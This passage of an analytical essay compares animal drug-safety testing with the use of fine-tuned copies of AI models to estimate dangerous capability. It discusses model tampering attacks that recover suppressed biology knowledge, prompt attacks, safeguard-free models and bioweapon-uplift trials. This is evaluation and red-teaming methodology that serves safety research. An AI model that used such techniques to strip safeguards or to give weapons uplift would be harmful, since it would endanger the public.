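
The two sets of figures are compatible. Most drugs do not cause most kinds of harm, so a drug is usually unlikely to cause a particular one even before any test. If 94% and 1.11 applied to the same harm, a dog test that found no harm would have raised the chance of safety from about 93.4% to 94%. Magee also presents predictive values as the Bayesian approach, but the likelihood ratio is the number used in Bayes' theorem to update a belief. Bailey and colleagues chose the better measure of how much animal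 tests add.

Their data are more open to question. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry objected to the data set, and Bailey and Balls (2019), in *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*, say they fully rebutted its concerns. One problem is that the human data included reports from patients after drugs went on sale. These reports can capture reactions too rare for any animal study to find, and counting those reactions as misses lowers the ratio for a clean result. The researchers also treated the absence of a report as evidence that a drug did not cause a harm, when perhaps nobody had looked for it.

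Larger studies have nevertheless found a similar pattern. Clark and Steger-Hartmann (2018), in *A big data approach to the concordance of the toxicity of pharmaceuticals*, used more than 1.6 million reports of adverse events on 3,290 drugs over more than 70 years. Disturbed heart rhythms in dogs were a good predictor of the same problem in people. But the absence of harm in animals was a poor predictor of safety in people, as Bailey and Balls pointed out.

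In *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, Liu and Fan (2026) extended the approach to 7,565 drugs and excluded reports made after the drugs went on sale. Most ratios for clean results were still close to 1. Ratios for harmful results depended on how precisely the researchers described the harm. The ratio was 322 for liver inflammation caused by the immune system, but 2.2 for "hepatotoxicity", which covers many kinds of liver damage. Fatigue also had a low ratio, since animals can't report feeling tired.

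Dose complicates all these comparisons. Toxicologists often give animals far more of a drug than any patient will take. If a rat's liver fails at a high dose and the company therefore keeps the human dose low, patients may never suffer liver damage. The rat test then counts as a false alarm, even though it may have prevented the harm. Liu and Fan tried to allow for this by separately analyzing cases where blood levels in animals and people were within a factor of ten. Only 94 kinds of harm showed a significant association in that analysis, compared with 850 in the full data.

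### Two harms the animals missed

Some failures have a known mechanism. TGN1412 was an antibody that activated immune cells called T cells by attaching to CD28, a protein on their surface. On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London received it at about the same time. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, all six were in intensive care within 16 hours with a cytokine storm, a massive release of the chemical signals that cause inflammation. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

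The company had tested the antibody in monkeys at 5 to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It chose monkeys because the outer part of their CD28 has the same sequence as the human version, according to the review *TGN1412*. This choice was sensible by the standards for a relevant species. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* confirmed the match in 25 monkeys and found that the antibody attached about equally well to monkey and human T cells. But monkey T cells did not show the rise in calcium that accompanies activation.

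Later research found that the likely reason was a difference in which T cells carry CD28. In people, a group of T cells that have already encountered an infection carry it and can release large amounts of inflammatory signals. The corresponding cells in these monkeys do not carry it. The company had compared CD28 itself in the two species but not which cells carried it. *Living in LALA land?* adds that the antibody's other end, which attaches to different immune cells, also contributed and that researchers have probably underestimated its role.

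Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, caused harm much more slowly. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1993 trial with 15 participants. The drug seemed to work well and caused few problems for eight weeks. The researchers had stopped the trial by week 13. Seven participants developed liver failure. Five of them died and two needed transplants.

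The highest dose in the trial was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day. Dogs had received 12 times as much for 90 days, monkeys 100 times as much for 30 days, and rats 2,000 times as much for 30 days, without significant abnormalities. A later review of the animal data by the US National Academy of Sciences found nothing that would have warned the researchers.

Fialuridine damages mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Some evidence suggests that human mitochondria have a protein that carries the drug inside and mouse mitochondria lack it. Xu and colleagues tested whether the harm depended on human cells by giving the drug to mice whose livers consisted mostly of transplanted human cells. These mice became severely ill within days at a dose that ordinary mice tolerated for two weeks, and the visible damage was confined to the human parts of their livers. At a lower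 dose, ten times the one used in the human trial, blood tests showed signs of liver damage after 14 days. A similar drug that is safe for the human liver did not harm the mice. The experiment is strong evidence that the harm depended on human cells, but the researchers already knew what harm to look for, so it doesn't show how well such mice would predict an unknown one.

### Saccharin and the false alarm

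Cancer tests in rodents have produced many false alarms. *Animal to human translation*, a review of studies that compare animals with people, describes an analysis of 287 drugs tested for cancer in rodents. The tests were positive for 161 drugs, but only about 20% of those had evidence of causing cancer in people, compared with about 15% of all the drugs. A positive result therefore made such evidence only slightly more likely.

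The best-known false alarm is saccharin, an artificial sweetener. In the 1970s, researchers found bladder tumours in male rats fed a diet containing several per cent sodium saccharin, often from before or soon after birth. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban in 1977, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead.

Later work traced the tumours to crystals containing calcium phosphate, which form in rats' urine at very high doses of sodium saccharin. The crystals injure the bladder lining, and the constant regrowth can lead to tumours. Rat urine is unusually prone to forming these crystals because it is concentrated and rich in protein. Studies of people who used saccharin found no consistent increase in bladder cancer. In 1999 IARC's experts concluded that the mechanism was not relevant to people, and the US dropped its warning label soon afterwards.

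As with the male rat's kidney tumours, the saccharin result in animals was real and repeatable, and toxicologists needed to know the mechanism to explain why it didn't apply to people. They had treated saccharin as a possible human carcinogen for more than twenty years. That false alarm was a problem, though a much smaller one than missing a carcinogen would have been.

### Opposite conclusions from the same mice

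Researchers can also disagree about a stand-in when they have the same data. In 2013 Junhee Seok and colleagues published *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They measured how gene activity changed in people with burns, injuries or exposure to a bacterial toxin, and compared this with changes in the corresponding mouse genes. The changes in mice explained less than 10% of the variation in the human changes.

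Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa reanalysed the data in a 2015 paper whose title replaced the original's "poorly" with "greatly". Seok's group had started with all the genes that changed significantly in people. Takao and Miyakawa kept only those that changed significantly in both species and found rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

An invented example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients, 150 of them also change in mice, and 130 of those change in the same direction. The mice match the patients on 87% of the genes that changed in both species, but on only 13% of all the genes that changed in patients. Because Takao and Miyakawa left out every gene that didn't change in the mice, their comparison can show whether the shared changes are similar, but not how much of the human illness the mice reproduce.

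Neither approach measures how often a change in mice also occurs in people, which is what a researcher with a new mouse result would want to know. That calculation should start with all the genes that changed in mice, including those that didn't change in people. The National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023) similarly warns that when comparing how animals and people break down chemicals, someone who knows the literature can easily choose a set of chemicals that shows high or low agreement, even without meaning to.

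### Using an imperfect predictor

Toxicologists have long allowed for error by setting human doses well below the doses that animals tolerate. Liu and Fan describe a default safety factor of 10 for the first dose of a new drug. For chemicals in food, regulators commonly use 100, which is a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people multiplied by another 10 for differences among people.

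These numbers are conventions, and the evidence suggests that they don't always leave a large safety margin. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* cites a comparison of poisonous metal compounds in which the toxic dose for rats was between 2.5 and 152 times the toxic dose for people, with an average of 12. A factor of 10 would have been too small for a compound with the average ratio. No ordinary factor would have helped with fialuridine, because rats had tolerated 2,000 times the human dose. A safety factor can correct for an animal that is less sensitive than people, but not for one that lacks the mechanism that causes the harm.

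The TGN1412 trial changed how companies choose the first dose of high-risk drugs. The volunteers had received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the highest dose given to monkeys. Later laboratory work suggested that this was close to the dose with the greatest effect on human immune cells. After an expert group led by Gordon Duff investigated the trial, regulators began to recommend that companies use human cells as well as animals to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people. They also recommended that companies start at or below that dose and treat volunteers one after another. This protects people even when the animal is a poor model, as long as the company can detect the relevant effect in human cells.

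Companies also test drugs in a rodent and a non-rodent. Monticello and colleagues found that harm in people was more likely when both species showed damage to the same organ, and less likely when neither showed any. In Olson's survey, 27% of the human harms appeared in the non-rodent but not the rodent, which is a good reason to keep testing in both. But a second species helps less if it misses the same harms as the first, and tests in four species did not reveal fialuridine's toxicity in people.

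In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for replacing some animal safety tests, beginning with those for antibody drugs, with methods such as computer models and tests on human cells. The agency aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, partly because over 90% of drugs that appear safe and effective in animals never win approval. This figure is weak evidence about safety tests. As Magee points out, drugs also fail because they don't work or won't sell, and the drugs that fail have passed computer and cell tests as well as animal tests. TGN1412 is a better argument for tests on human cells, but the new methods will need their own records of correct and incorrect predictions.

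### The drugs missing from the record

Toxicologists can calculate these rates only because companies kept the animal results and the human outcomes for the same drugs. The record still has a large gap, because companies usually abandon a drug that seems too toxic in animals, and nobody finds out whether it would have harmed people.

This gap can distort the measure that Bailey and colleagues prefer. If companies abandoned three-quarters of the cases in which animals showed harm, whether or not people would have suffered it too, only the top row of the earlier table of 1,000 comparisons would change.

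| | Harm in people | No harm in people |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm in animals** | 24 | 32 |
| **No harm in animals** | 104 | 672 |

Sensitivity falls from 48% to 19%, because the record no longer includes most of the harms the animals caught. The likelihood ratio for a clean result falls from 1.6 to about 1.2, close to the 1.11 that Bailey and colleagues found for dogs. The animals still detect harm just as well as before. Both predictive values also stay the same, although in practice companies abandon the drugs with the worst findings, which probably lowers the positive predictive value.

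Bailey and colleagues acknowledge in *Predicting Human Drug Toxicity and Safety via Animal Tests* (2015) that very toxic drugs are under-represented in their data, which they say makes it virtually impossible to gauge what animal tests really contribute. They included only drugs that had reached the market, so that human results would be available, but this excluded every drug abandoned earlier. Liu and Fan included experimental drugs, but only those with at least one reported harm in both animals and people, so a drug with no reported harm in animals could not appear in their data.

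Companies can't collect the missing data by giving people drugs that look dangerous, but they can record every drug they abandon and the animal result that led to the decision. Researchers could then estimate how much these cases might change the rates. AI developers face the same problem if they withhold or restrict a model because its fine-tuned copy scored highly.

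## Whether scores from tuned copies predict later performance and real harm

Researchers have few cases in which they can compare a tuned copy's score with what people later got the original model to do, or with the harm people did using it. Drug companies, by contrast, can compare a drug's effects in animals with its later effects in people. Researchers know more about whether fine-tuned models' results predict other test scores.

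### Forecasting larger models from smaller copies

On some tests, small models score no better than chance, and scores start to rise once models pass a certain level of general ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast that point by fine-tuning models that still scored at chance.

They measured general ability by a model's pre-training loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Fine-tuned copies began to beat chance at a higher loss than untuned models did, and more training examples raised that starting point further. Snell and colleagues described the pattern with the formula

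*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*,

where *E* is the loss at which scores start to rise, *D* is the number of training examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants estimated from the copies' results. To make a forecast for untuned models, they set *D* to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain.

In an invented case where *α* is 1, copies trained on 8,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.2, copies trained on 1,000 at 2.1, and copies trained on 125 at 2.0. Each eightfold cut in training data lowers the starting point by 0.1. A five-example prompt has 25 times fewer examples than the smallest training set, which lowers the starting point by about another 0.15, so untuned models given that prompt should start to improve at a loss of about 1.85. No single copy's score would be a good estimate for an untuned model, and the forecast relies on how the scores change as the training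 set shrinks.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On four general tests, in subjects such as school mathematics and grammar, the forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. On two of the tests, the method worked when the first untuned models to improve had needed about four times as much computing to train as the best model used for the forecast. On the other two, it worked only up to about twice as much. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of research on such sudden improvements, lists this short range as a limitation.

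The larger models already existed, so these were forecasts of known results. The researchers also estimated that Meta's Llama 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion weights, but they could not check this because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion.

The method is more useful for planning ahead than for testing a model before release, because a developer can directly measure how the current model does with five examples in the prompt. The forecast is also for an ordinary prompt, so it doesn't estimate how well the model could do with the best possible one.

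### Ranking models after equal training

Fine-tuning can also make comparisons between models fairer. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models. Those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on a test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on a test of school mathematics, than older models trained with the same amount of computing. Around that time, some developers had begun to include material resembling the tests in their models' original training.

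The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same large set of practice material, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests. Older models gained the most, and some that had been guessing improved by more than ten points. As a check, they gave the practice material to only some of the older models, which recreated the original gap. Training all of them on it removed the gap again.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 tests. They used Kendall's *τ* to measure how well two tests agree. It is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average *τ* rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after training. If there are no ties, this means two tests agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before training and 88% after. Agreement improved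 for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests.

The researchers chose tests that suited the method. Each had at least 1,000 training examples, and they excluded six because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Many dangerous-capability tests have far fewer examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) suggests a way to do without a separate training set. It reports a similar improvement in agreement after training on one example and then using reinforcement learning on the test's remaining questions.

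Tuned copies can rank models correctly but still give the wrong scores. Suppose three models could reach 20%, 30% and 45% with the best possible prompts, and their tuned copies score 60%, 68% and 75%. The ranking is correct, but if the danger level is 50%, all three copies exceed it even though none of the originals does. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend testing models without extra training to find out how they perform as released.

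A ranking is more useful when the developer already knows how dangerous one of the models is. OpenAI reasoned this way when it compared its tuned copy of gpt-oss with o3. Such a comparison is fairest when both models receive the same training.

Equal training may also hide differences that matter for safety. After training, one common factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across models and tests, so the scores mostly reflected general ability. A model that was unusually good at one dangerous task before training might no longer stand out.

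### Altered copies and prompts on the original

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the comparison a developer needs. It made the comparison between prompt attacks and altered models that UK AISI describes.

The researchers used eight methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of dangerous biology. They saved several versions from each method and added one public model, making 65 in all. When they tried to recover the knowledge, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then tried a private prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

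The altered copies gave cautious upper limits on what prompt attacks could achieve, but poor estimates of the attacks' actual results. One suppression method reduced the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, while the best altered copy scored 66%. A developer who used that copy's score to predict the result of these attacks would have been 38 points too high, though a better prompt might have recovered more.

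Che and colleagues also tested whether results from altered copies could help predict the success of the strongest prompt attack. Predictions based on a few other prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with actual success. Adding results from altered copies raised the correlation modestly, to 0.83, but did not consistently help predict how well prompt attacks worked on average.

Copies trained on biology papers gave the cautious limits, but copies trained on ordinary encyclopedia text, which recovered less, tracked the results of the prompt attacks more closely. A developer may therefore need one copy to set an upper limit and another to make an estimate.

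The copy's score was not even a dependable upper limit for models that had nothing suppressed. The original Llama model scored 70% on the biology test. The best prompt attack raised this to 75%, but the best altered copy reached only 71%. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning produced more compliance with harmful requests than the best prompt attack did on eight of nine versions of the model. The exception was a helpful-only model, which had few refusals left to remove. A stronger attack, which works over several turns of conversation, often did as well as fine-tuning or better, so the copy's score was an upper limit only for the weaker attacks.

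All of this evidence comes from versions of one fairly small model. Many of the 65 versions were saved at different points in the same training run, so they are not independent cases. Recovering knowledge on one biology test was also a weak predictor of a model's results on another test, written by UK AISI.

### Scores after release

A developer could also check a copy's score against the best results that outsiders later get from the released model. For gpt-oss, someone would have to fine-tune the published weights with better data or newer methods and repeat OpenAI's tests. If the new copy scored much higher, OpenAI had underestimated how much fine-tuning could raise the score. If it didn't, the result would support OpenAI's estimate only to the extent that the copy's makers had tried hard to raise the score. Most people who adapt a published model want it to do something harmless, so their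 versions' scores are poor evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

A model's measured ability can also rise without any change to its weights. A new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a common software flaw from 5% to 71%. If a tuned copy had scored 30% with the old tools, that would have looked like a generous upper limit but would have been too low. The comparison shows how far a model can exceed a score obtained with poor prompting, but it did not include a tuned copy, so it cannot show how well one would have predicted the increase.

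Better tools would also improve the copy's performance. To check whether the fine-tuned copy had predicted the original's later performance, a developer would have to test both with the new tools. Otherwise, a higher score for the original might show only that the tools had improved since the copy was tested.

### Giving people a model without safeguards

A good score doesn't by itself show that a model helps people do more. To test that, researchers measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. In one of Anthropic's trials, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy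 Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, as descriptive ratios without intervals. In groups of this size, one or two unusually good or bad plans can change the ratio considerably.

"Safeguards removed" could mean a helpful-only copy, or the ordinary weights with separate filters switched off. Either way, the trial measured what people could do if they got past the safeguards, which is closer to the prompted ceiling than to ordinary use. It also measured planning, and someone who can write a good plan may be unable to carry it out.

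An earlier Anthropic trial, from 2024, came closer to comparing a copy with its original. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports that it involved 30 experts in three groups and used both the standard and helpful-only versions of Claude 3. The trial found no significant uplift. With about ten people per group, it could have detected only a very large effect, so it doesn't show that the two versions were equally useful.

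Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that tested whether a pre-launch version of Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. The difference was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a comparison between two models can't show this, because both might help a great deal. The result is also weak evidence that the two models are equally helpful, because the trial had few participants and one had an extreme score.

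### High scores on a computer

Two larger trials published in 2026 used released models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, either with several leading models or with only the internet, and spent up to 13 hours on the longest. The models had their normal safeguards, but about 90% of the people who used them gave no sign of trouble with those safeguards.

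Access to the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The researchers' main figure is 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which they describe as a multiple of accuracy but is actually a ratio of odds. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices who could use the models scored 25.3%. A developer who used the model's score to predict the novices' score would have guessed nearly double the actual result. Novices may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

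The novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. However, a few participants had found some of the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. On a long virology problem, the models gave no advantage over the internet. Both groups had received the research paper most useful for solving it, so the models may have had little to add.

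### High scores in the laboratory

The results were much weaker when novices had to do hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models for eight weeks. Both groups could use the internet. Their tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus.

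METR (2026) notes that before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the trial could use o3 and other leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hong and colleagues describe these as the companies' current models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. They do not describe the models as helpful-only copies, so the models may still have refused some requests.

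The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 participants with access to models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of the tasks, added after the trial, estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those without (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

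The trial was too small because the work was harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. By a standard calculation, a trial needs roughly 500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

| Trial | Participants | What the assisted group used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
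| Anthropic, Claude 3 | 30 experts | Standard and helpful-only versions | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude with safeguards removed | 2.53 times for Opus 4, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 |
| Reflection | 20 | Pre-launch Beam or Kimi K3 | No significant difference between models |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 novices | Released models with safeguards | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
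| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Released models without safety filters | Ratio of success rates 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two 2026 trials fit this explanation, but they also differed in their tasks, participants and measures of success. A later study of the laboratory trial found that some of the failures began during work on the computer.

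*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined conversations and notebooks from the participants who had used models. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. This made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

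But many of those people had requested several pieces, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 participants used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Models had often given bad advice on this choice, although making it required no laboratory skill.

The 41% may be too high as an estimate for everyone else, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the finding shows that the models' high test scores failed to predict human success partly because the models performed worse on this task, with novices' questions, than they had on the tests. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poor prompts, so a new trial might find more uplift.

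A helpful-only copy, which refuses nothing, would not have helped a novice who received a confident wrong answer about which DNA to use. Capability-specific training might have corrected the advice, but the copy could then have done something for these users that the released model could not.

### From laboratory success to harm

Even if a trial found large uplift, real harm would not necessarily follow. The laboratory trial supplied equipment and materials, and divided the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to obtain everything, complete the whole process and avoid getting caught.

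Estimates of that last step are forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. According to Hong and colleagues, experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models in the original trial to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Their forecast about outbreaks would be even harder to check because such outbreaks are so rare.

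### Outcomes that never enter the record

Of these five trials, only the small 2024 one lists both a helpful-only model and a standard one, and none tested whether a copy's score predicts real harm. Five trials are also too few to calculate a sensitivity or a predictive value like those for animal tests, and they used different models and measures. Some compared AI with the internet, while another compared two AI models.

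Developers may restrict or safeguard the models whose copies score highly, which makes it harder to learn from later events whether the scores predict real harm. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections partly because of its uplift trials, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues. If nobody ever uses the model to make a weapon, the trials may have overstated the risk, or the protections may have worked.

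Low scores can be tested more directly, because developers are more willing to widely release models whose copies score low. If one of those models later helped someone cause serious harm, investigators might discover that the copy's score had been too low. Understated scores are therefore easier to detect than overstated ones, but only after the harm has happened.

A long period without harm is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that developers release 20 models after their tuned copies score below the danger level, and no attack follows. If each model independently had a 14% chance of leading to an attack, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks (0.86^20). The record would therefore not rule out a 14% risk per model, which is far too high when the harm could be catastrophic.

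Researchers can collect some of the missing results without waiting for an attack. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus to study skills that could also serve a dangerous purpose. A developer that has restricted a model because its tuned copy scored high could run a similar trial, giving some volunteers the copy and others the original. The trial would show whether people accomplish more with the copy than with the original, and would provide results for the models most likely to be missing from the record.
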